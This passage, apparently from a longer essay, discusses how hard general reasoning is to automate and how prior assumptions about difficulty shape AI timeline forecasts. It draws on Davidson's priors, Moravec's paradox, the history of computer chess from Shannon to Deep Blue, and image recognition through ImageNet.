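# How hard is general reasoning for machines? Prior assumptions about difficulty and forecasts of AI progress

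## What a difficulty prior is and what counts as general reasoning

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will be able to do things that only people can do now. Every forecast contains an assumption, often unstated, about how hard those abilities are. Forecasters disagree in particular about the difficulty of general reasoning, which means working out answers to unfamiliar problems across many subjects without training specific to each one. Some think this is the hardest thing a mind does, and therefore the last thing a machine will do. Others see no reason, before looking at specific evidence, to expect it to be harder than playing chess or recognising objects in photographs, which machines also once could not do.

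The underlying disagreement is about how hard we should expect an ability to be for machines when we know only that no machine has it yet.

### Priors and reference classes

A difficulty prior is a probability distribution over how much time, effort or computation it will take to automate an ability, held before seeing specific evidence about that ability. It is a distribution because nobody could sensibly name a single date without such evidence. A person might, for example, give a one in ten chance of success within a decade and even odds within fifty years, and leave some probability for it taking many centuries. Evidence then shifts these probabilities, but the starting point matters for a long time if the evidence is thin.

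Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), turned the question into a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which is usually treated as the start of AI research. Once a year they receive a message that gives the number of AI researchers and the amount of computation they used, and confirms that nobody has yet built a machine that matches people across the full range of human abilities. They learn nothing about which programs worked or why. The problem is to decide what probability they should assign, in 2021, to success by some later year. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, an explainer of Davidson's model, contrasts this approach with that of another forecaster, Ajeya Cotra, who reasoned from the inner workings of AI and a comparison with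 the human brain.

Ignorance alone does not determine what probability to assign, though. *Thoughts on short timelines* points out that if ignorance justifies a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years, it would seem to justify 10% for advanced nanotechnology too. Forecasters usually draw a prior from a reference class, which is a set of past cases. Davidson tried several, including ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and technologies that transformed work and society. For general reasoning, an obvious class is the set of abilities that machines lacked for decades and then acquired, such as chess and image recognition. But this class excludes abilities that nobody has managed to automate, so it may make unsolved problems look more tractable than they are.

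Playing chess and recognising images are narrow abilities because each covers one bounded kind of task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, but definitions differ in important ways. Davidson means software that could match any person at practically every kind of mental work without costing more than that person would, and he counts a collection of narrower systems working together. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they deliberately exclude specialised, economically valuable know-how. A machine could meet that standard years before it could do the best chemists' work for a chemist's wage. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, given as a date or as probabilities over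 dates. Two people who expect the same progress in AI can publish different timelines for AGI if they define it differently.

### Hard for people and hard for machines

In this debate, "hard" can mean hard for people or hard for computers. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, while almost anyone can outline the cats in a photograph. Erdil pointed out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that the order of difficulty is reversed for computers, which could do the multiplication in the 1950s but caught up with people at picking out objects in images only in the 2010s.

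The gap was once dependable enough to use for website security. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) proposed keeping automated programs off websites by asking each visitor to find the cats among twelve photographs of cats and dogs. People passed 99.6% of the time in under thirty seconds. The designers expected computers to have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing, barring a major advance in machine vision.

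Moravec's paradox, the best-known statement of this mismatch, is that adult reasoning tasks are easier for machines than the perception and movement of a small child. Some tasks, such as adding two single-digit numbers, are easy for both people and machines, so the tempting conclusion that whatever is hard for us will be easy for machines, and the reverse, goes too far. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes the more modest claim that the two rankings of difficulty are poorly aligned, so we can infer little about one from the other. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan regards the paradox as a statement of technologists' values more than of fact.

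Erdil thinks there is a real connection and that evolution hides it. Natural selection worked for so long on seeing and moving that nearly everybody does them well, and people tend to judge a task easy when they see little difference between the best performers and the rest. Chess looks hard because a grandmaster is so much better than a casual player. If Erdil is right, a wide spread of human talent at a task is a sign that machines will learn to do it well sooner, and the prestige of reasoning is a poor argument for its difficulty. His explanation is speculative, as he says. But a difficulty prior is only about how hard a task is to automate, and even the modest claim about poor alignment is enough to show that reasoning need not be the hardest thing to automate just because it is the most demanding thing people do.

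That second kind also depends on the methods available. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, discusses a 2013 economics paper by Frey and Osborne which assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules. That was a reasonable description of software at the time. Over the next decade, deep learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples, produced systems that perform many tasks even though nobody understands their internal steps. A difficulty prior therefore has to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet, which is a good reason to keep the distribution wide.

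### Three things people mean by "general reasoning"

Researchers have no agreed definition of reasoning in machines, let alone of general reasoning. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey of work on the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, noted this lack of agreement, and *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) reviewed the definitions in influential papers and still found the meaning unclear. Many amount to "thinking about something logically", which leaves "logically" undefined. The term also covers several kinds of inference. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are; induction goes from observations to a rule; abduction goes from observations to a likely explanation. A definition of general reasoning also has to specify how wide a range of subjects the inferences must cover. The 2024 essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline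 Crux* notes that writers use different names for it, including "system II thinking", "planning" and just "intelligence".

**Solving novel problems.** The same essay requires both careful step-by-step thinking and the ability to apply it in new situations. Hendrycks and colleagues list a similar ability, "on-the-spot reasoning", as one of ten components of general intelligence. They would test it with deduction, induction, planning, working out what other people believe, and inferring an unstated rule from feedback on right and wrong answers. *Language and Thought* (2025) sets a lower bar, requiring only reasonably good inferences across many domains by something more than memorisation. It concludes that large language models such as GPT-4 already meet this standard and that no other kind of AI does.

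It is hard to say which problems are "novel" to a language model, because its training text contains an enormous number of worked problems. *Language and Thought* credits a model with reasoning unless the question and answer appeared together in the training text as a single sequence. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* takes seriously the possibility that apparent successes are simple extensions of examples in that text. One writer can therefore count a correct answer as reasoning while another counts the same answer as something close to recall. Human performance isn't a clear standard either. The essay gives the example of seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe, which has simple rules but which hardly anyone could play in their head without long practice or tools.

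**Learning new skills efficiently.** *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses "intelligence" for what others call general reasoning, and defines it as how efficiently a system learns to handle new tasks, given its built-in knowledge and experience. Chollet argues that developers can produce any level of skill at a task with unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. In his example, a person who plays chess well must have used a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing how to play. A chess program can play equally well without that ability, because its skill can come from the intelligence of the researchers who built it.

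This usage has its own problems. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. This efficiency may also not be a single ability. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* lists cases where people learn from little experience, such as driving a car after a few dozen hours, picking up a new job, guessing the rule of a visual puzzle from a couple of examples, and finding the trick that solves a hard mathematical problem, and asks whether these are all basically the same skill. If they are not, it makes little sense to assign them a single difficulty prior.

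**Doing open-ended work.** Here the standard is research, engineering or strategy, where part of the job is deciding what the problem is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2021 report on AI risk, was concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks of this sort. In Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares placed "good" computer programming and theorem proving a hair's breadth from full AGI, while stressing that bad versions of either did not count. (In the discussion that followed he narrowed the claim to certain kinds of theorem proving.)

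Open-ended work requires many abilities besides reasoning. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning and 0 out of 10 for storing new information in long-term memory. A system with those scores could do well on unfamiliar puzzles but be a poor researcher, because a research project depends on remembering what one learned last month.

Several claims in the dispute change their standing with the usage:

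| Claim | Solving novel problems | Learning efficiently | Open-ended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and image recognition are fair precedents | Plausible: this is another ability that a test can score | Doubtful: skill at one task need not reflect an ability to learn others | Weak: the work combines many abilities |
| General reasoning will come last | An open empirical question | An open empirical question | Close to true by definition |
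| Once it arrives, other abilities will follow quickly | Does not follow | Plausible: each new skill would need little data | Plausible: the system could do AI research itself |

The columns are easy to confuse. For example, someone may defend the claim that reasoning comes last by citing scientific research, where the claim is nearly true by definition, and then apply it to puzzle-solving, where it needs evidence.

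Writers also disagree about whether general reasoning comes in degrees. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* calls it "very much a matter of degree", while *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* treats general intelligence as binary. If it comes in degrees, forecasters have to specify how much of it they mean, since there may be no single date when it arrives. If there is a threshold, partial successes could be poor evidence of how near the threshold is.

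### Ordinary difficulty or hardest last

People who hold the ordinary-difficulty view have about the same difficulty prior for general reasoning as for image recognition or chess. They accept that reasoning may turn out to be much harder, but they expect anyone who claims this to give evidence.

On the hardest-last view, general reasoning is the hardest ability and the last that machines will acquire. One reason for this view is that reasoning seems to draw on narrower abilities, which would therefore have to come first.

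People who hold the hardest-last view need to define reasoning carefully. *The AI Progress Paradox* observes that solving a problem, as with chess, reveals how it differed from human-level general AI. That may be true, and Chollet would agree that a chess program was never the goal. But if people stop counting each ability as "real" reasoning once a machine has it, reasoning will come last by definition, and the view no longer predicts anything.

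The choice between the views changes the expected date because the more probability a forecaster puts on the far future, the less is left for the next few decades. One input to Davidson's model is the first-trial probability, the chance assigned to success in the first period of a research effort, before any failures are observed. If each calendar year since 1956 counts as a trial, raising that chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from about 1% to about 9%. The prior still matters after decades of failure. In Davidson's framework, a probability below roughly 5% has to come mainly from having thought, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. These figures are for AGI as a whole, and general reasoning alone could arrive earlier. Someone who holds the ordinary-difficulty view may still expect a long timeline if they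 think all the remaining abilities are very hard.

A difficulty prior also affects the order in which a forecaster expects abilities to arrive. In a 2024 essay, Erdil expects AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science before the work of plumbers, surgeons and car mechanics. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast discussion with him, describes agency and common sense as still difficult for AI despite advances in reasoning. On the hardest-last view, this sequence should not occur, so a forecaster who holds that view can use the list of things machines still cannot do as a rough measure of how far they are from general reasoning. The same list is much weaker evidence for someone who considers reasoning ordinarily difficult, because a machine might reason well across many subjects before it can repair a car.

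## 1950 to 1997: chess as the test of intelligence, and Moravec's observation

### Why researchers chose chess

For several decades, many people expected that a machine that played chess well would be able to think. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, explained in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) how a general-purpose computer, then still a novelty, could play a tolerably good game. He conceded that a chess program might have no practical importance, but he hoped it would help solve similar problems of greater significance, including translation between languages, simplified military strategy, the orchestration of melodies and logical deduction. He believed machines for all of these were possible in the immediate future.

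Shannon had several reasons for starting with chess. The rules and the goal are sharply defined, the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and its separate squares and pieces suit a digital computer. People also generally thought that playing well required "thinking", so a good program would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by the word. (Many later narrowed it.)

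People had little evidence that chess required general intelligence. *The AI Progress Paradox* points out that the only known chess players were humans, who have general intelligence, so it was natural to suppose that the game required it. But observing only humans can't show which of their abilities chess needs.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs with the programmer Cliff Shaw, saw chess as a standard task for studying how complex information processing works. They expected the research to help with practical applications later. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon said in 1957 that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

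In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter suggested that if programs could ever beat anyone at chess, they would be "programs of general intelligence" rather than chess programs. They would be as temperamental as people, and might turn down a game because they would rather discuss poetry. He offered this as speculation and personal opinion. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls that it seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he allows that hindsight might be colouring his memory.

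Unlike Simon's forecast, which was about timing, Hofstadter's was about what the best chess requires. It implied that no machine would beat every human player until machines had general intelligence. A program that beat every human player but could do nothing else would refute it, no matter when that happened.

### How a program chooses a move

A computer could in principle play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game, but Shannon showed that this would take far too long. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of forty moves on each side gives about 10^120. A machine that checked a million lines a second would need around 10^106 years to choose its first move. Shannon wrote "over 10^90 years", which understates his own figures. A practical program has to stop early and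 estimate who is ahead.

The chess program begins with move generation. It lists every legal move in the current position, then every legal reply to each of those moves, and so on to a chosen depth, producing a tree of positions.

Next comes evaluation. The program gives a number to each position at the ends of the branches, with high numbers good for White and low numbers good for Black. Shannon's illustrative formula amounts to adding up points for each side:

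points = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5(D + S + I) + 0.1M

K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of a side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are the numbers of its doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are recognised weaknesses, and M is the number of its legal moves. The score is White's points minus Black's. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, one more doubled pawn than Black, and ten more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, so White is ahead by two and a half pawns. The king's weight is so large that losing the king outweighs everything else.

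Chess players supplied most of the knowledge in this formula, and Shannon guessed the weights of 0.5 and 0.1. He warned that such a formula is useful only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, when White has captured and Black has yet to recapture, it would show White a queen ahead.

The program then chooses a move by minimax, which allows for an opponent who is trying to beat it. At Black's turn it assumes the reply with the lowest score, and at White's turn it picks the move with the highest. The table shows a small tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The figures in the last column are from Shannon's example, and the other scores are made up to fit them.

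| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after second reply | Score after third reply | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +9 | +2 | −7 |
| C | +4 | −6 | 0 | −6 |

Move B could lead to the highest score, +9, but Black would never allow it. White plays A, because the worst that can follow is +1. With a deeper tree, the program starts at the ends of the branches and works back one turn at a time, taking the lowest score on Black's turns and the highest on White's. *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958, reprinted 1988) describes an early program that did this to a depth of two moves for each side, using a score based on material and mobility.

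Much of this work is unnecessary. Move A guarantees White at least +1. Once the program finds that Black can answer B with −7, it can discard B without examining the other two replies, because they can't make B better than A. With C, it can stop at the second reply, −6. It reaches the same decision after evaluating six positions instead of nine. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Newell and Simon invented this method, called alpha-beta pruning, and John McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno each invented it independently.

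The saving grows quickly with depth. With 30 moves available at each turn, a full search of two moves by each side ends in 30^4, or 810,000, positions. If the program tries the best moves first, pruning reduces this to 2 × 30^2 − 1, or 1,799. The number still grows exponentially, but pruning lets a program look up to twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

Early programmers doubted that examining every move would be enough. Human masters cannot do this and look at only a few promising lines, and Shannon proposed a similarly selective search as an improvement on the exhaustive one. According to Dr. Dobb's, Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program was the first that aimed to imitate how grandmasters play. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* reports that selective search remained more popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and more efficient algorithms made exhaustive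 programs stronger.

### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon also attempted general reasoning directly with their General Problem Solver (GPS), which they reported on in 1959. An earlier program, the Logic Theorist, had proved theorems in logic. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) describes both programs as early steps in a career devoted to a single question, the nature of the human mind. That interest shaped the design of the programs, which This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell* describes as codified versions of rules of thumb that people use.

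A user gave GPS a problem and a goal, and the program broke the goal into subgoals and tried to achieve them. It looked for a difference between the current situation and the desired one, then chose an action known to reduce differences of that type. If it couldn't take that action yet, making the action possible became a new subgoal. People do the same when they sharpen a blunt saw so they can fell a tree. In a logic problem, the difference might be that a formula contains "or" where the goal contains "if", and GPS would search for a rule that converts one into the other. GPS solved quite a few logic problems this way, according to Middlesex University's *The General Problem Solver*.

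The method was general but weak, both because it contained no facts about any particular subject. A person had to describe each new subject to GPS, including the possible actions and the differences each could reduce, and the program still had to search for a solution. If a problem allows ten actions at each point and the solution takes twelve steps, there are 10^12 sequences to consider. A rule of thumb that narrows ten actions to two leaves only 4,096, but a rule that good usually comes from knowing the subject.

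Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that by 1965 researchers had realised that their main programs all used rules of thumb to guide a search through possible steps. Some then came to believe that the essence of intelligence was a large store of specific knowledge. In the 1970s this led to "expert systems", programs filled with what specialists know about one field. Newell didn't accept that knowledge had replaced search. He observed that search kept reappearing in the new programs, except where the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge put in.

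GPS's failure to become a general reasoner is evidence that a good method with little knowledge is not enough. It is weaker evidence that general reasoning is exceptionally hard, because the attempt came so early and on such small machines. Newell remarks in a footnote that one could date the start of serious AI to when computers first had 4K of main memory.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match by 3½ points to 2½.

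Deep Blue's basic method would have been familiar to Shannon. The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013), an excerpt from a magazine profile of Hofstadter, explains that the machine followed moves and replies for six or more steps, scored the resulting positions with a fast evaluation function, and played the move that led to the best score. It could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, while Kasparov could consider perhaps a few dozen before he had to decide.

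Over three minutes, a reasonable time for a tournament move, that speed amounts to about 59 billion positions. Newell reports a million positions per move for the successful programs of the mid-1970s, so Deep Blue could examine nearly 60,000 times as many. Because the number of possible positions multiplies with every turn, that increase extends an exhaustive search by only about three turns, or about six with perfect pruning. Chess programs needed enormous gains in computing power to search a little further ahead, which helps explain why the victory Simon predicted within ten years took forty. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued that the performance of AI in general tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware.

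Deep Blue also refuted Hofstadter's forecast. It had beaten the best player in the world, but it couldn't discuss poetry or do anything else besides play chess. The Dish quotes Hofstadter's later response, "so what?" He said we learned nothing from the victory about how people play chess or how Kasparov understands a board. That is a fair complaint from someone who studies human thought, but in making it he accepts that a machine can play chess at the highest level without anything resembling human understanding, which was the point at issue in 1979.

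### Why the success stayed in chess

Chess gives a search program nearly everything it needs. The rules determine exactly which moves are legal and how each one changes the position. Both players see the whole board, and chance plays no part. Checkmate is unambiguous, and players had spent centuries working out which features of a position tend to lead to it.

Few other tasks are like this. A doctor choosing a treatment has no complete list of possible treatments, can't be sure what each one will do, and has no agreed formula for scoring the patient's condition halfway through. Even within games, the method relies on having few enough options. In a passage quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki, McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, observed that chess programs capture some human abilities but depend on the limited effective branching of the tree of moves. IBM's engineers had specialised further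 by building chips solely for chess.

The general idea of search did spread, as Newell's account shows, but the knowledge that made search effective in chess could not be carried over to other tasks. Matching that performance at another task required a new way of describing the situation, a new list of actions and a new evaluation function, and for many tasks nobody knew how to write them.

According to Newell, each early program showed that a machine could do one well-defined, difficult task, such as checkers, symbolic integration or the analogy questions in IQ tests. By the mid-1960s some researchers objected that these programs couldn't manage the supposedly trivial things we call common sense. For about a decade, many worked on tiny problems such as how a monkey might reach some bananas, modelled on tasks that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had set a chimpanzee. Expert systems then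 drew attention back to difficult, specialised work, but they also lacked common sense. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) gives the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it contains no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

### Moravec's observation

Moravec came to the question of how hard tasks are for machines by trying to make machines see and move. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) recalls the mood of the mid-1960s, when programs had played games and proved theorems nearly as well as people, almost at the first attempt. Researchers then connected computers to cameras and mechanical arms, expecting to give the programs a richer world to reason about.

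A good camera image reached the computer as about a million numbers, each giving the brightness or colour of one point. Nothing marked which numbers belonged to a person and which to a teacup. The researchers simplified the task to brightly coloured blocks on a dark table. Even then, the machine could only sometimes find a block and pick it up, although it used larger programs and more powerful computers than those that had handled chess and calculus. A mobile robot called Shakey, built around 1970, took about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene. Another, the Stanford Cart, crossed cluttered rooms in one-metre steps and computed for about fifteen minutes before each step, so a twenty-metre journey took five hours.

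The best-known statement of the contrast is in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes the passage, in which he writes that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. In *The Universal Robot*, he used chess as the example. Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked, had produced two desk-sized computers that played at grandmaster level, as long as somebody typed in the moves. Robotics at the time could provide only a complicated, unreliable machine to pick up the pieces.

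Moravec explained the contrast by evolution, much as Erdil did later. Over hundreds of millions of years, large parts of the brain became highly efficient at seeing and moving, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The parts of the brain that do abstract thought are poorly organised for it, and we are bad at it in absolute terms. We overestimated our skill because until recently nothing else competed with us. In *Mind Children* he calls deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and says it is not intrinsically all that difficult but "just seems so when we do it".

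This explanation accounts well for our poor judgement of how hard it is to see. It is less convincing as an argument that reasoning is easy, because an ability can be recent and still depend on everything that came before it. Moravec accepts as much: the same passage holds that reasoning works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. In a reply to comments published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he called it a "giant mistake" for Newell, Simon, McCarthy and their followers to have expected full intelligence from "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". If he is right about this, a program that reproduces only the veneer should do well on tidy problems and fail on ordinary ones. That is roughly what GPS and the expert systems did. (Later writers have challenged both the observation and the evolutionary story.)

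In his 1983 history, five years before *Mind Children* appeared, Newell called it a "myth" that people's higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate while the abilities they share with animals, such as recognition, were very difficult. He traced the belief to a division among researchers in the 1950s and 1960s. Those who wrote programs to manipulate symbols worked on games, theorems and puzzles, while those who preferred networks and continuous quantities worked on recognising characters, speech and images. Each group chose the tasks its tools handled most easily, and the two became so separate that by 1971 the main international AI conference had decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition. On this account, reasoning seemed easy partly because of which problems the symbol-manipulation researchers chose.

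Neither man was neutral. Newell had spent his career on problem-solving programs, which in the "myth" were only an add-on to the real work of recognition, and he warned readers that he was a partisan in some of the history he told. Moravec believed that robotics would bring the fastest progress on the hardest problems. Both report that programs did well at formal problems and lacked common sense, so they disagree less about the facts than the word "myth" suggests. They disagree about whether success at formal problems should count as automating reasoning.

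### What people concluded from chess

Many people concluded from chess that success at one ability is little evidence of generality. Deep Blue supports this about as clearly as a single case can, since it played chess at the highest level and could do nothing else. But much of its skill came from its designers, in line with Chollet's point about chess programs. If a program became good at chess by a method that also worked on unrelated tasks, the method would be evidence of generality.

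Pessimists also cannot infer from machines' decades of losing at chess that general reasoning was far away, since winning did not show that it was near. Chess is more useful as one entry in a reference class. Kasparov's defeat came 47 years after Shannon's paper, so a forecaster who holds the ordinary-difficulty view and uses chess as a precedent should start from 47 years, not the ten that Simon expected.

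People also concluded that human intuition ranks difficulty badly. Researchers had expected a camera and an arm to be minor additions to a reasoning program, and Hofstadter had expected the best chess to require a whole mind. Both mistakes came from treating what people find hard as a guide to what is hard for machines. They don't show that general reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec's examples of easy reasoning were chess, checkers, calculus and theorem-proving, all formal tasks for which people had prepared small amounts of clean information. General reasoning about unfamiliar problems also needs a good deal of common-sense knowledge and intuitive problem-solving, which Moravec grouped with perception and movement as areas where the computers of 1991 were a million times less capable than people.

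Moravec's timetable put human-like reasoning last, although he is best known for arguing that reasoning is easier for machines than perception. He expected robots with roughly the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, robots that learned like small mammals by 2020, and robots that could simulate their surroundings, perhaps as smart as monkeys, by 2030. Meanwhile, conventional reasoning programs would become superhuman on their own kind of problem. He expected a machine with most of the abilities of a human being only in the 2030s, when engineers would join those programs to a robot's model of the world.

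## 1966 to 2016: image recognition and Go

### The Summer Vision Project

In 1966, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned to build much of a visual system in one summer. *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), a memo dated 7 July, set out the plan. The programs would first divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the shape and surface of each region, and finally name the objects. The team would start in July with balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, on a plain background. In August it would move on to objects with busier surfaces, such as a cigarette pack, and then to tools and cups.

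Papert promised only "a significant part" of a visual system, though people often retell the project as a plan to solve vision in a summer. He chose the task partly because summer workers could each take a piece of it. Still, his timetable allowed about a month to get from bricks to cups, which shows how easy he expected vision to be.

Under the plan, programmers would write down what each kind of object looks like. The programs would find connected patches of constant colour or texture in a picture, trace their outlines and break each outline into lines and curves. A cylinder, for example, has one face with a smooth convex outline and another outlined by two parallel straight lines joined by two parallel curves. If the patches matched this description, the program would report a cylinder.

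This is a sensible way to find a cylinder on a plain background, but nobody can write a similar description of a cat, which may be curled up, seen from behind or half hidden by a sofa. Vision was still a major research topic for the group three years later, and *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) describes the work in detail.

### "AI-complete" problems

By the 1990s, some reference works ranked vision among the hardest problems in the field and called it "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would amount to building a generally intelligent program. Shapiro's *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article from the late 1990s, listed vision as AI-complete along with natural language, learning, robotics and several other problems.

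The term "AI-complete" comes from "NP-complete", which in the theory of computation describes a family of problems so closely related that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Mathematicians can prove that a problem is NP-complete, but calling a problem AI-complete was an informal judgement that it draws on everything a mind can do.

There is a reasonable argument that vision may require general intelligence. A white smear on a table is probably flour if there is a rolling pin beside it and paint if there is a brush, so even naming what is in a picture can depend on knowing how people live. Shapiro wrote only that general intelligence may be necessary if we take "interpreting" an image broadly enough. This is plausible if interpreting a photograph means explaining everything that is going on in it, but it doesn't follow that a machine needs general intelligence to say that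 the photograph contains a cat.

The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, was less careful. Its 1993 entry *AI-complete* defined such problems as "just too hard" and gave building a system that can see as well as a human as the first example. According to the entry, all attempts so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" the problems seemed to require. The 2003 version of *AI-complete* repeated this explanation with the year updated.

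Anyone who accepted this view should have expected human-level vision to arrive at the same time as AGI. They should also have expected the first machine that could see as well as a person to be able to do nearly everything else.

### How a convolutional network learns to label a picture

The programs that eventually learned to recognise objects are convolutional networks, which perform a long series of simple calculations on an image. The calculations use numbers called weights, which a training program adjusts until the answers are mostly right, without anyone writing a description of a cat into the program.

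The network receives an image as a grid of numbers that give the brightness at each point. (A colour image has three such grids.) The first layer contains small filters, each of which might be a 3 × 3 block of weights. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it and adds up the nine results. It then moves the filter along and repeats this until it has covered the whole image.

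Suppose each of a filter's three rows is −1, 0, +1. On a patch where every row reads 10, 10, 200, dark on the left and bright on the right, each row contributes 190 and the total is 570. On an evenly lit patch the total is 0, so the filter detects vertical edges where the image changes from dark to bright, left to right. Because the network uses the same filter everywhere, it doesn't have to learn to detect these edges separately in each part of the picture.

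Next, the network replaces negative totals with zero. Without a step like this, several layers in a row could compute no more than a single layer. Many networks then shrink the grid by keeping only the largest number in each small block, so that moving an edge by a pixel makes little difference. The second layer applies its own filters to the results of the first, and so on. In a trained network, early filters usually respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns such as fur, eyes or wheels. The final layer produces a score for each category, and the network converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

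Training starts with random weights, so the first answers are useless. Given a photograph labelled "bagel", the network might assign that label a probability of 0.001. The training program measures the error as −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct label. Here the error is 6.9. It would be 0.7 if p were 0.5, and zero if the network were certain of the right answer. The program then works backwards from the last layer to the first, using calculus to find how a slight increase in each weight would affect the error. It adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

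new weight = old weight − η × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

The number η sets the size of the step and is usually small. The program repeats this over the whole collection of photographs many times. Filters for edges and ears develop because they reduce the error, without anyone programming them in.

Researchers had used networks of this kind to read handwritten digits since around 1990. They needed far more labelled examples and much faster computers to identify everyday objects in photographs.

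### ImageNet

The labelled examples came from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs that online workers sorted into more than 20,000 categories. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, an annual contest that began in 2010 used about 1.2 million of these photographs in 1,000 categories. Every group trained its program on the same images, and the organisers scored all the programs on a single set held back for testing.

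A program could name five categories for each picture, and its "top-5 error" is the percentage of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%.

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A program using features designed by people | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

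AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, beat the 2012 runner-up by roughly ten percentage points. The runner-up's error of about 26% was only slightly better than that of the winner two years earlier, so AlexNet's lead was far larger than the field's progress over those two years. Other groups soon switched to the same method, and the organisers ended this part of the contest in 2017.

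In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94%, which it described as the first published result to surpass the human figure of 5.1%. (*Introduction to Computer Vision* gives the credit to ResNet, which came later that year.)

That human figure is the score of one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) compared two people with GoogLeNet. Both people used an interface that showed thirteen sample pictures next to each category name. The first, who had practised on other images from the collection, labelled 1,500 pictures and got 5.1% wrong. The second labelled 258 and got 31 wrong, an error of 12.0%, while GoogLeNet missed 15 of the same pictures. A network had therefore beaten one of the two people by 2014. A score based on 1,500 pictures has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, so the February 2015 lead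 over the other person was too small to mean much, though ResNet's lead was more convincing.

The contest also suited machines in some respects. ImageNet has many similar categories, including 120 breeds of dog. According to *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, people mostly made mistakes by confusing similar categories or by not realising that the right category was on the list. These mistakes are largely failures of specialist knowledge and memory.

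A later comparison supports this. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) used corrected labels that allowed more than one right answer per picture. The best human labeller scored 97.4% on 1,000 images, and two recent networks did better. But the same person scored 99.0% on objects, slightly ahead of the networks, and only 95.4% on living things.

### What remained unsolved in vision

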